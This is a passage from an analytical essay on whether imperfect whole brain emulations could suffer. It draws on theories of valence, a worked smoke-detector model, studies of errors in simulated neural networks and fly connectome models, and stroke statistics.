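A faulty emulation would presumably predict badly, since its senses and body would not behave as the original's did. Suppose E is 10 in the original brain and rises to 50 after the emulation starts. The emulation feels bad while E rises. If E then stays at 50, valence is zero, and if the emulation learns to cope and E falls to 20, it feels good during the fall. So on this theory a steady fault is unpleasant only at first. Other versions compare the rate of improvement with the rate the system expected. On those, an emulation that kept expecting to improve and never did could feel bad for much longer. Small differences between theories of valence can reverse the prediction, and none of these theories is well enough established to settle the matter.

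Another theory, by Oren Kolodny and colleagues, treats pain as the loss of a limited resource, "confidence". Parts of the brain compete to control behaviour, and each stakes some of its confidence when it competes. It recovers what it staked only if it succeeds, and the animal feels the depletion as pain. An emulation with a broken motor pathway would fail at everything it attempted, so its pain should increase if this theory is right and the rest of the emulation works.

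Edelman's most useful example for emulations is simpler and comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who pointed out that people hardly notice their breathing until the gases in their blood go out of bounds, and then they panic. An emulation would have no real lungs or blood, so its brainstem would need readings from a simulated body. In a real body, receptors signal too much carbon dioxide by firing faster. If the programmers forgot to include these receptors, the emulation would probably not panic, because a lack of firing doesn't indicate danger. If they included them but fixed their firing rate too high, an otherwise accurate emulation could feel as if it were suffocating for as long as the program ran.

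### The smoke-detector principle

An emulation would inherit the original brain's circuits for fear and pain, and evolution may have made those circuits easy to set off. Metzinger quotes the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's remark that human motives "often benefit our genes at the expense of quality of life". Nesse's smoke-detector principle explains why so much fear and pain is unnecessary. People put up with a smoke detector that responds to burnt toast because missing a fire would be far worse. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that often flee from nothing over those that occasionally fail to flee from a predator. Nesse's principle concerns evolved defences, and applying it to emulations is an inference.

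Let p be the chance that a threat is present, given what the animal can see and hear. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying quiet is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × (cost of a missed threat) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a missed threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and p is the probability of a threat, the alarm should sound whenever 100p > 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. At that threshold, 100 out of 101 alarms are false, and the animal is still right to respond to all of them.

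To see what errors would do, suppose that threats are present in one moment out of 1,000. The detector receives a signal that averages 0 in safe moments and 3 in dangerous ones, and fluctuates around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For p to reach 1%, the signal must be about ten times likelier in danger than in safety. With these curves, that happens when

e^(3x − 4.5) = 10, or x ≈ 2.27

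so the alarm should sound whenever the signal exceeds 2.27. Now let errors in the emulation double the standard deviation, while the threshold stays where evolution put it.

| | Original detector | Noise doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Safe moments with a false alarm | 1.2% | 13% |
| Threats detected | 77% | 64% |
| False alarms for each threat detected | about 15 | about 200 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Added noise makes the emulation afraid for no reason about eleven times as often, and it also makes the detector less accurate.

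Most errors in an emulation, however, would be constant rather than fluctuating like this. A synapse that the software missed stays missing, so the error permanently raises or lowers the detector's signal. If the signal is always 2 units too high, the alarm sounds in 39% of safe moments. If it is always 2 units too low, false alarms practically disappear, but the detector misses nine out of ten threats. Random errors that persist would leave some emulations frightened much of the time and others almost fearless. The average over many emulations might look moderate even though hardly any individual emulation was.

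Biological pain systems can fail in either direction. Some people inherit a nonworking version of a sodium channel in their pain-sensing nerves and never feel pain. Others inherit an overactive version of the same channel and have attacks of burning pain. Errors in an emulation could likewise weaken or strengthen pain signals, and a low threshold for pain doesn't determine which would happen. Even a system with a low threshold would produce little or no pain if errors cut off most of its inputs.

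The comparison with pleasure weakens the argument further, because noise increases the false alarms of any detector that is normally off, including one for something pleasant. A detector for ripe fruit might have the same noise but a higher threshold of 3, because missing some fruit does little harm. It would originally go off by mistake in 0.13% of moments, so false fear would be about nine times as common as false pleasure. After the noise doubled, the fruit detector would go off by mistake in 6.7% of moments, and false fear would be only about twice as common. The errors would make false fear much more frequent, but they would increase false pleasure by a larger factor.

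Even if every threat detector is biased towards alarm, that doesn't show that the brain as a whole is biased towards distress. A terrified animal doesn't eat or mate, so selection has also produced circuits that end fear and dull pain, and errors could strengthen those circuits as easily as weaken them. An alarm also has to last to cause much suffering, and whether a failing brain would settle into a stable state of distress is a separate question.

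It would help to know how pleasant experience is from moment to moment in an ordinary, undamaged brain. Metzinger and colleagues at Mainz tried to find out in small pilot studies with philosophy students. Each student's phone vibrated at ten random times a day for a week, and each time the student judged whether they would choose to relive the moment just before in an afterlife. On average they chose 31% of the moments, and 28% in a second study that asked about reliving them in this life instead. Metzinger treats these results as exploratory and not as significant data. Some students protested that most of their moments were neutral. He suspects they were explaining the result away, but they may have been right, because the question didn't distinguish dull moments from painful ones.

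## The view that the risk peaks in partly accurate emulations

Errors could cause silence in some emulations and suffering in others. A very poor emulation may be too disordered to feel anything, while a very good one should feel much as the original did. The risk of suffering would then be highest in emulations accurate enough to have experiences but not accurate enough for those experiences to be normal.

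This third answer is largely a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have argued in print that the risk peaks at an intermediate level of accuracy. Two sources come close. An online explainer, *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?*, warns that imperfect uploading could damage an emulation so that it suffers but is still useful enough to run, for instance as a research subject. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Carl Shulman, who expected experiments that alter emulations to leave them "cognitively impaired or mentally ill in most cases". His prediction is about deliberate changes to a working emulation, though, and impairment isn't always unpleasant.

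### When there is a peak

The risk of suffering is, as before, P(experience) × P(distress, given experience). Greater accuracy should raise the first factor and lower the second, so the product can rise and then fall. With invented figures:

| | Poor | Partly accurate | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(experience) | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| P(distress, given experience) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Risk of suffering | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.045 |

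Experience is 30 times as likely in the partly accurate emulation as in the poor one, and the chance that it is distressing is only a third lower, so the risk is 20 times as high. Moving to the accurate emulation only triples the likelihood of experience and cuts the chance that it is distressing to an eighth of its previous level, so the risk falls. The risk keeps rising as long as each small gain in accuracy raises P(experience) by a larger percentage than it lowers P(distress, given experience).

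"Distress" has to mean feeling bad most of the time here. If it covered any suffering at all, the chance of distress in an accurate emulation of a person would be close to 1 rather than 0.05, and the accurate emulations would be the riskiest. Even with the narrower meaning, the peak is fairly fragile, because it disappears if that chance is above 0.12 / 0.9, or about 0.13.

Other inputs remove the peak completely:

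| Change to the figures | Poor | Partly accurate | Accurate | Risk as accuracy grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(experience) is always 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.045 | Falls |
| P(experience) is always 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | Falls |
| P(distress, given experience) is always 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.36 | Rises |

Sandberg has proposed a "principle of assuming the most" (described on the event page for *Personal Identity, Model Welfare & Step-wise Transhumanism toward Whole-Brain Emulation*). Researchers who follow it assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. The principle is a rule of caution, but anyone who took it as an estimate would give even poor emulations a high chance of experience, and would therefore consider the worst emulations the most dangerous.

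At the other extreme, someone might think that only brain cells can produce consciousness. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Mogensen notes that this view is consistent even with the principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. If the view is right, the risk is zero at every level of accuracy.

The risk peaks in partly accurate emulations only if experience becomes much more likely as the copy improves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively endorse part of this. They think that sufficiently accurate human emulations would be conscious, and that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. But a badly wired emulation can use as much computation as a good one. They also think that some AI systems built quite differently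 from brains could be conscious, so an inaccurate emulation could still be a good candidate for consciousness.

### Awake before it can remember or speak

Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success ranks generic waking activity below the activity of a particular individual. Emulations would plausibly reach these stages in that order. Waking activity probably depends on features that most human brains share, such as the arrangement of the arousal systems, so builders could fill gaps in the scan with typical values. Memories and personality probably depend on the strengths of particular synapses, which a connectome doesn't include.

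An early emulation might therefore be awake, with working circuits for fear and pain, but have no memories, no settled personality and no ability to report what it felt. Newborn babies are in roughly this position, and most people think they can feel pain. The emulation's builders would have less evidence of distress than a parent does, because a baby can cry.

The stages may not be so far apart, however. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap relies on scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail, finer events stop mattering to the larger pattern, as the exact currents in a computer chip don't matter to its arithmetic. They hope that a complete scan and parts list at that level would be enough to achieve the higher stages too. If so, waking activity, memory and speech could arrive almost together, and few emulations would be in the dangerous middle stages. But an emulation at the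 right level of detail could still go wrong if its builders guessed some parameters wrongly.

Early emulations may also run only briefly. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, expert forecasts for human brain emulation usually concern simulating a brain for a few seconds. A model could do that without reproducing the brain's slower forms of regulation. Lifeboat Foundation's workshop slides, *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation* (January 2025), stress that biological processes other than the electrical activity of neurons may affect experience, on timescales from milliseconds to years. An emulation could therefore start out accurate and drift into the partly accurate range as it ran, although nobody has shown that this would happen.

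Cost gives operators a reason to keep some faulty emulations and not others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Operators would soon stop one that produced only noise, but might keep one that did useful work badly. It is unclear how much subjective time that emulation would live through while it ran. *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?* describes a scenario in which hundreds of subjective years pass within minutes or hours. The first source estimates a maximum speed of about five times real time, which would limit an hour's run to about five subjective hours.

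### Emma's abnormal states

The most detailed published description of an emulation passing through a partly accurate stage is a thought experiment. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080 that combines scans of thousands of volunteers into a single emulation called Emma. Many of her parameters start as averages across all those brains. At first her processing is so incoherent that crediting her with beliefs or desires would be a stretch, and it isn't clear whether she can be conscious, though her resemblance to a human brain suggests that she can. After several million years' worth of trial and error, her processing resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she plausibly has a disjointed stream of sensations, emotions and thoughts. She becomes coherent after roughly another million years' worth.

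An invented example shows how averaging thousands of healthy brains could produce such a bad one. Suppose a synapse's effect is the product of two properties, which are 1 and 4 in one brain and 4 and 1 in another. The effect is 4 in both. Each property averages 2.5, and the product of the averages is 6.25, so the averaged synapse is more than 50% too strong.

Emma's history fits the view that partly accurate emulations are the most at risk of suffering, but Bradley and Saad don't make that claim. They use her case to argue that making such a mind safe could easily involve mistreating it, and they say they aren't predicting that her case would be typical. They do count confusion and mental impairment among the ways her makers cause her to suffer.

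Bradley and Saad write that Emma's makers could watch for states that correspond to pain in humans and prevent her from entering them. But for much of her training she would be in states "well outside the normal human range of brain states", where neuroscience might be no guide. They add that she might undergo "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't have or even imagine.

They also allow for alien benefits, so the strangeness of a state isn't evidence that it is distressing. Strangeness does make distress harder to detect, and it is a reason to be less sure of the invented 0.4 in either direction.

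Emma's history also shows why the riskiest stage need not contain the most suffering. After she becomes coherent, her makers spend about 10 million subjective years shaping her goals. Suppose her incoherent stage lasts 3 million years and her dreamlike stage 1 million, and treat the invented risks as the share of each stage that she spends in distress:

- incoherent: 3,000,000 × 0.006 = 18,000 years
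- dreamlike: 1,000,000 × 0.12 = 120,000 years
- coherent: 10,000,000 × 0.045 = 450,000 years

This leaves out the stress and fear that her makers deliberately induce. Most of the distress still comes after she is coherent, because they run her for longer. Most of it could come earlier if builders discarded thousands of partly accurate emulations for each good one they kept.

### Less experience, or different experience

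Partial accuracy might also reduce the amount of experience without making it any more or less pleasant. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that experience can come in fractional amounts. His example is a computer whose logic gates each give the right output with a probability of, say, 99%. It will nearly always go wrong on a long program, since the chance of completing even 1,000 operations without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

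Bostrom imagines a program that would produce a conscious mind on a reliable computer, and an unreliable computer that, by rare luck, passes through exactly the same states when running it. He then considers a series of such lucky runs on computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with gates whose outputs are completely random. The reliable computer produces the full experience and the random one produces none, because it isn't running the program at all. A sudden cut-off between them seems arbitrary. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, since every part of the computer is equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so that one run might contain 0.85 of a mind. A pain reduced from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two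 do.

If this applied to faulty emulations, it could remove the peak. If the partly accurate emulation has 0.3 units of experience and the accurate one has a full unit, the expected suffering in the partly accurate emulation falls from 0.12 to 0.036, below the accurate one's 0.045.

Bostrom's idea of fractional minds probably doesn't apply to most errors, though, because it requires a run that matches the intended program. An emulation with missing synapses or weak inhibition departs from that program, even if its computer runs the wrong model perfectly reliably. The emulation would resemble the original person less, but it would fully feel whatever it did feel. Bostrom and Shulman similarly list how robustly a computer implements a computation as something that could affect the quantity of experience, and valence as part of its quality.

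In a thought experiment of Searle's, which Bostrom discusses, the intermediate stage is much worse. Surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips. The person finds that they are going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. On Bostrom's account, the person wouldn't be bewildered in this way, because the experience doesn't change in quality as it diminishes. Searle's chips make no errors, so his story isn't evidence about faulty emulations, but it does describe someone who is horrified partway through becoming a machine and shows no outward sign of it.

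### Accuracy is not one quantity

The curve requires a ranking of emulations from poor to accurate, which builders probably couldn't produce. An emulation whose only fault is weak inhibition would probably feel very different from one whose only fault is wrong memories, and it makes little sense to ask which is more accurate overall. A researcher whom MIT's McGovern Institute quotes on brain emulation says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

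Even an accurate brain model could be given the wrong body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a dispute over how much this would matter. One view is that a brain may need its usual exchanges with a body just to stay stable, and that a generic body could make learned abilities useless. Another is that a simpler body might be adequate if it gave the brain a working feedback loop with its surroundings and the brain could adapt. To adapt, the brain would need plasticity, the capacity of neural connections to change, which the builders would also have to emulate correctly.

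The view is more defensible if it attributes the danger to uneven accuracy rather than to a level of accuracy on a single scale. An emulation that was mediocre in every respect might feel nothing, but one that reproduced the arousal and pain circuits well and the circuits that restrain them poorly could be in a terrible state, even if it was 95% correct by most measures. Improving an emulation could then make it worse off if the builders repaired its arousal systems before its pain control.

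Whether the risk is highest in such emulations, or anywhere in particular, depends mainly on four questions:

- What does each class of error do to a network's activity? If activity either recovers or collapses, few emulations will be stuck in between.
- How often do faults in real brains hurt? This is the best available evidence on P(distress, given experience), for which 0.4 was only a guess.
- Which of the mechanisms that cause pain, fear and hallucinations in damaged brains would also exist in software?
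- Is distress a stable state? An emulation that soon settles down after a fright is much better off than one that returns to terror whenever something briefly calms it.

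## What errors do to simulated neural networks

Researchers have deliberately damaged many simulated networks, mostly to find out how much precision a computer chip or a connectome needs. They weren't studying suffering, so any conclusion about emulations is an inference. Their results suggest that the kind of error often matters more than its size.

### A neuron with 2,000 synapses

Take a neuron with 1,000 excitatory synapses that supply 100 units of input between them, and 1,000 inhibitory synapses that supply 90. Its net drive is 10. Now give every synapse its own independent error of 20%. The errors mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the resulting shift is

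0.2 × √(1,000 × 0.10² + 1,000 × 0.09²) ≈ 0.85

An error half as large does far more if every synapse of one kind shares it:

| Error | Excitation | Inhibition | Net drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Independent 20% errors in every synapse | about 100 | about 90 | 10 ± 0.85 |
| All excitation 10% too weak | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| All inhibition 10% too weak | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| Each synapse missing with probability 20% | about 80 | about 72 | 8 ± 1.7 |

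A uniform bias of 0.85% in the excitatory synapses would shift the net drive as much as the 20% random errors typically do. The effect of biases relative to random errors also grows with the number of synapses. If 10,000 synapses of each kind supplied the same totals, the random errors would shift the drive by about 0.27, while the biases would shift it by the same amount as before.

Even if the software misses synapses at random, part of the effect is systematic, because a missing synapse can only remove input. On average, this neuron loses a fifth of its excitation and a fifth of its inhibition, and therefore a fifth of its net drive. Builders who knew how often their software missed synapses could correct the average by making the remaining ones 25% stronger.

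### Quiet, irregular and synchronous networks

In a network, a neuron's inputs change when the other neurons fire more or less. The neuroscientist Nicolas Brunel published the standard model of this in 2000. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same simple units as the fly models. Four fifths of the neurons are excitatory, one fifth are inhibitory, and the connections between them are sparse and random. An inhibitory synapse is g times as strong as an excitatory one, and every neuron also receives random excitatory spikes from outside the network. Because excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by four to one, the excitation and inhibition from within the network cancel when g is 4.

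The network's behaviour depends mainly on g and on the strength of the outside drive:

- **Quiet.** Inhibition dominates and the outside drive is too weak to bring neurons to their firing threshold. Almost nothing fires.
- **Irregular.** Inhibition dominates (g is above 4) and the outside drive is moderately strong. Each neuron fires at unpredictable times while the total activity stays steady, roughly as in the cortex of an awake animal.
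- **Synchronous.** Excitation dominates (g is below 4), and neurons fire together at high, regular rates. Synchrony can also appear when g is above 4, if the outside drive is very strong or close to the threshold. The population then oscillates, although individual neurons still fire irregularly.

In the irregular regime, feedback from inhibition keeps the average input close to the threshold. Let D be the outside drive as a multiple of the drive that would just reach the threshold. Brunel's approximation for the firing rate is then

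rate ≈ R × (D − 1) / (g/4 − 1)

where R is 10 spikes per second for his usual settings. With D = 2 and g = 5, the neurons fire about 40 times a second. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what various errors would do:

| Error | Approximate firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Every synapse 10% too strong | 44 |
| All excitation 10% too weak | 23 |
| All inhibition 10% too weak | 80 |
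| All excitation 50% too weak | 0 (quiet) |
| All inhibition 20% too weak, or more | No moderate rate is possible |

Weak excitation does less damage in the network than it did to the isolated neuron, which lost all its net drive. The network's inhibitory neurons also receive less excitation, so they fire less and inhibit the others less. Weak inhibition does more damage. A 10% error doubles the firing rate, and at 20% inhibition no longer restrains the neurons, which fire close to their maximum rate.

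The margins depend on where the network starts. Inhibition can weaken by a fraction 1 − 4/g before activity runs away, and excitation by 1 − 1/D before activity dies out. With g = 8 and D = 1.1, inhibition could fall by half without a runaway, but a 9% loss of excitation would make the network quiet. We therefore can't say in general whether a biased emulation would go quiet or fire too much, and one region of a brain could go quiet while another fired too much. The synapses in Brunel's model are also fixed, whereas real neurons slowly adjust their sensitivity to restore their usual level of activity (homeostatic plasticity). An emulation that reproduced this might correct a moderate bias by itself.

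An emulation whose cortex doesn't respond or fires in unison plausibly has no experience, because cortex in either state scores low on the perturbational complexity index. If, for example, inhibition is 10% too weak and neurons therefore fire twice as often as they should, the emulation is harder to classify. Its network may still be in the irregular regime, where experience seems most likely to continue.

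### Coarse, noisy and missing synapses

In *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) tested how precisely a simulation needs to store its synaptic strengths. They used a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with almost 80,000 neurons and about 10,000 synapses per neuron. They rounded the synaptic strengths, which follow a bell curve in the original model, to a small number of values. They then ran the network for 15 simulated minutes and compared how often neurons fired, how irregularly, and how much in step with each other.

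Careless rounding of synaptic strengths distorted the network's activity. With only two permitted values, the simplest scheme placed them 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. This made synaptic strengths vary much more than in the original, and firing rates also varied too much. Placing the two values one standard deviation on either side of the average fixed the problem. When neurons differed in how many inputs they received, as in the original model, one value for each type of connection was enough.

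This robustness is impressive but limited. The rounding left the average strength unchanged, so the study tested random errors, not biases. Dasbach and colleagues also compared overall statistics, which can match even if the wrong neurons fire. The timing of individual spikes changed, as they expected in a network that is probably chaotic. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, such a network could produce a convincing waking state without resembling any particular person.

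Engineers face similar errors when they build chips whose circuits physically imitate neurons. A chip may have no room for some of a network's synapses, and it sets the strengths of the others imprecisely. Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues simulated both problems in *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014). One of their test networks was a 2,673-neuron model of memory in the cortex. Each stored memory is an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network returns to after a disturbance, and the patterns take turns being active.

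The memory network showed graceful degradation as up to half of its synapses were deleted. It declined gradually, without recovering or suddenly collapsing. Patterns became briefer or disappeared, and the gaps between them lengthened. With half the synapses gone, a weak cue could be less than half as likely to activate the right pattern as in the intact network, and an active pattern was worse at suppressing its rivals.

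The deletions also affected inhibition more than excitation, although every synapse was equally likely to be deleted. Inhibitory cells lost some of the inputs that made them fire and some of the outputs through which they inhibited other cells. If 20% of synapses are missing at both steps and an inhibitory cell's firing is proportional to its input, the inhibition reaching other cells falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its proper level. Software that missed every type of synapse at the same rate could therefore build an emulation with weak inhibition. In this network, weaker inhibition raised the average voltage of the excitatory cells but did not cause runaway activity, and the peak firing rate within active patterns hardly changed.

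When Petrovici and colleagues simulated a neural network with random errors in synaptic strength, the errors mostly averaged out between large groups of cells. But errors of 50% still badly disrupted the network, because each excitatory cell received all its background input through a single synapse. Some cells stopped firing and others fired far too often. When the researchers gave each cell 100 background sources instead of one, most of the normal behaviour returned. An emulation might have the same weakness wherever a few cells or synapses control many others, as some small cell groups in the brainstem do. Errors there could leave the whole brain too aroused or barely aroused, though the same errors would average out in the cortex.

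Another of their networks, a chain of six groups of neurons in which each group passes a volley of spikes to the next, failed abruptly. One typical volley reached the end of the chain until between 30% and 40% of the synapses were missing. Strengthening the surviving synapses to restore the average input kept the chain working with as many as 90% of the synapses missing. Both networks tolerated heavy random damage once someone had corrected its average effect, but that correction requires knowing what the average should be.

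### A 1% error in the fly's compass

A circuit of just over 400 neurons keeps track of which way a fruit fly is facing. Some of the neurons work as a ring, and a bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns and persists in the dark. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) examined nine versions of this wiring. Four came from different flies. The other five came from three of those flies, with one step of the reconstruction changed, such as the synapse-detection software, the amount of proofreading or the rule for discarding weak connections.

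Yad and Nabila trained simulated networks on each of the four flies' wiring to remember a direction after the cue had gone. Training adjusted the gain of each neuron or cell type (how strongly it affects others) and how the cue entered the network and the answer came out. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, and after 40 time steps their typical errors were between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. They then took two networks per fly and multiplied all the weights by 0.99 or 1.01. This 1% change raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees, and a 2% change raised it to between 21 and 51 degrees.

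The network is sensitive to these errors because it needs a continuous attractor, in this case a ring of equally stable states, to hold any direction. Suppose each time step multiplies the stored signal by λ. If λ is exactly 1, the signal lasts. If λ is 0.99, only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of the signal is left after 40 steps, and if λ is above 1, the signal grows. Training had brought the corresponding number in these networks very close to 1, and changing every weight in the same direction moved it away. Networks trained on shuffled wiring were about as sensitive, so the fly's own wiring doesn't seem to be the cause.

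A structured error was also destructive. When Yad and Nabila silenced one class of inhibitory neuron, called Δ7, the error increased in all 31 networks they tested this way. In four pilot networks, the error after 200 steps rose from 4–18 degrees to 33–83 degrees.

Moving a trained network's settings to another fly's wiring failed almost completely, with median errors of 82 to 92 degrees. Settings also failed on a second version of the same fly's wiring that kept more of the weak connections, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees. Searching for a better overall strength hardly helped, which suggests that the pattern of connections was the problem. Yad and Nabila then tried refitting about 30 numbers, one gain for each cell type, in networks that had trained with some noise:

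| What differed in the new wiring | Median error before refitting | Median error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
| Synapse-detection software, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| The fly | 88° | 57° |

Refitting therefore repaired small differences between reconstructions but not larger ones. It also used the correct answers to the task, and the builders of a human emulation would have no such answers for most of its circuits.

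Ordinary measurement errors may already be more than half as large as the differences that an emulation of an individual has to preserve. In the comparison of reconstructions, changing the synapse detector changed one fly's reconstructed compass wiring by 78–83% as much as the wiring differed between the two most similar flies. On three other measures, the proportion ranged from 56% to 115%.

Training with random disturbances made the networks less sensitive to changes in their weights, but also less accurate. After all the weights were changed by 5%, networks trained with the most noise had an error of 22 degrees, compared with 67 for networks trained without noise. But their error was already 21.4 degrees before the change, compared with 0.6 for the networks trained without noise.

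Noise while a network runs can also help it tolerate errors. Olin-Ammentorp, Beckmann and colleagues (2019) explain this with a single neuron in *Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks*. Suppose the neuron's threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.5, so that it fires after two spikes. If an error reduces 0.5 to 0.49, it needs three. A noisy neuron sometimes fires after two spikes and sometimes after three with either value, so the error changes only the odds. On a pole-balancing task, their noisy networks tolerated inaccurate weights better than networks without noise. Leaving out the brain's natural noise to get a cleaner emulation might therefore make the emulation more fragile.

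Real flies don't seem to depend on such perfect tuning. Yad and Nabila reanalysed recordings from 15 flies and found that the mismatch between the compass and the fly's actual heading spread about eight times as much over 40 seconds in darkness as with a bright landmark. The real compass probably drifts, and the senses correct it. An emulation with a poor simulated body might lose that correction even if its brain was accurate.

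The compass results are the best evidence here that a tiny error can matter, but they come from simplified networks that learned one demanding task. Spiking networks, or models fitted to recorded activity, might tolerate errors better. After a 1% change, the compass networks also still carried a good deal of information about direction, though it was less accurate. If an emulated animal with this fault had experiences, it might feel lost or notice nothing.

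### Errors in whole-brain fly models

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the simple model behind the recent fly demonstrations. The model has about 127,400 neurons and one fitted constant, the effect of a single synapse, which is 0.275 millivolts. A resting neuron's voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Because the effect of a spike builds up and fades, the model's equations imply that this takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at once. If the constant were 10% too low, the number would be about 180, and if it were 10% too high, about 147.

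To test how much the model depends on its weights, they shuffled the weights and kept the constant the same. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. With shuffled weights, this happened in one run out of 100. The test shows that the original pattern matters, but it may exaggerate how much. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that researchers often tune a model until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled versions without tuning those separately.

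Activity in the model also spreads very little. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 neurons responded, or about 0.4% of the brain. This is partly because no neuron in the model fires without input. An inhibitory neuron therefore has nothing to inhibit unless other neurons are active, which Shiu and colleagues suggest as a reason for some of the model's wrong predictions. The lack of spontaneous firing matters even more for release, because deleting an inhibitory neuron from a resting fly model does nothing, whereas in a real brain the cells it restrained may be ready to fire. Models of this kind will therefore tend to underestimate positive symptoms.

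Losing inhibition can still release activity in the model when there is sensory input. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connects directly to a cell that can trigger grooming, but barely activates it. Shiu and colleagues found three inhibitory neurons in between. When they silenced those three of the simulation's 127,400 neurons, the touch neurons activated the grooming cell. Nobody had yet tried this in a living fly.

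Scrambling an earlier fly model caused runaway firing instead of stopping a signal. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, simulated 20,089 neurons in a resting state that was supposed to be active. They had to guess the connections from images of neurons in different flies, and their method found 71% of the known connections in a test set. Even so, they could stabilise the network by making synapses weaken briefly after heavy use. When they shuffled the connections, this no longer worked and the network fired as if in a seizure. The model in which scrambling stopped a signal is quiet at rest, while this one is active. A human brain is also active at rest, so this model may be the better guide in that respect, although its wiring was much less accurate.

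Realistic wiring doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that a vision model built on the fly's connectome was less robust than two networks without its detailed wiring under almost every disturbance tested. Such tests will be difficult to extend to bigger brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that the size, computing demands and many assumptions of large spiking models make it much harder to explore their parameters systematically. Fly results may also overstate how useful wiring is for emulating a human brain because, as Mineault notes, learning does more to shape the mammalian cortex. A human emulation would then depend more on synaptic strengths, which a connectome doesn't supply.

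### From activity to valence

These experiments measured firing, memory, accuracy or movement, not valence. Runaway firing isn't by itself evidence of suffering, because it might be a seizure without consciousness or be confined to a circuit that suppresses pain. To predict suffering, a researcher would need to know which circuits were overactive, what they do, and whether the rest of the network could still support experience.

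One of Liu's experiments comes closest. It simulates the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns which odours to approach or avoid. In the model, 307 dopamine neurons signal reward and 16 signal punishment. The network learns 60 odours in sequence, each paired with a reward or a punishment, and is scored on how well it remembers them at the end. Liu ran it with 200 combinations of values for seven properties that the connectome doesn't supply, such as how readily cells become active.

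Rewiring the inputs that carry odours to the learning cells made no clear difference in 99% of the combinations. Mixing up the connections of the reward and punishment neurons did much more harm. Among the 95 combinations in which the intact model learned well, the real wiring clearly outperformed the mixed-up version in 88% and never did clearly worse. Both changes moved connections at random, but only the second mixed up reward signals with punishment signals. An emulation might still work with millions of misplaced connections, yet go badly wrong if its builders confused two types of cell.

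The difference in numbers could also matter, because independent errors average out less well over 16 punishment neurons than over 307 reward neurons. If the neurons contribute about equally, the relative error in the total punishment signal would be about four times as large as in the reward signal (√(307/16)). This is an inference, and the errors could make the punishment signal either too strong or too weak.

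Even this model is scored on accuracy. A fly that confused reward with punishment would approach odours it should avoid, but the model does not show whether the fly would feel worse, better or nothing.

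## How often damage or stimulation of real brains causes pain, fear or hallucination

Doctors can ask patients how they feel, which nobody can do with a simulated network. A stroke kills a patch of brain, so it resembles a structured error. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors often add activity instead, by passing small currents through electrodes in the brains of awake patients and asking what changes. Studies of both therefore give rough base rates for the effects of losing tissue and of adding activity. Researchers collected these figures with patients in mind, so applying them to emulations is an inference.

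### What strokes take away

Most strokes cause losses of function. In *Trends in prevalence of acute stroke impairments*, Clery, Bhalla and colleagues (2020) counted eight impairments among 4,683 people on a register of first strokes in two inner London boroughs. The figures come from notes by each patient's admitting hospital team, so they describe the early days after the stroke. Among people who had strokes between 2016 and 2018, 62% had weak or paralysed limbs, 45% had slurred speech, 26% had trouble with language itself and 25% had lost some sensation. About a fifth had lost part of their field of vision, and a similar share ignored one side of space. The median patient had two of the eight.

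Nearly all of these are negative symptoms. Incontinence, which affected 29%, is a possible exception, because a stroke can release the bladder's emptying reflex from the brain's control. The list also reflects what doctors check when a patient arrives. They can see a weak arm, but the patient may never mention a hallucination, so comparing these figures with rates of positive symptoms probably exaggerates how much more common negative symptoms are.

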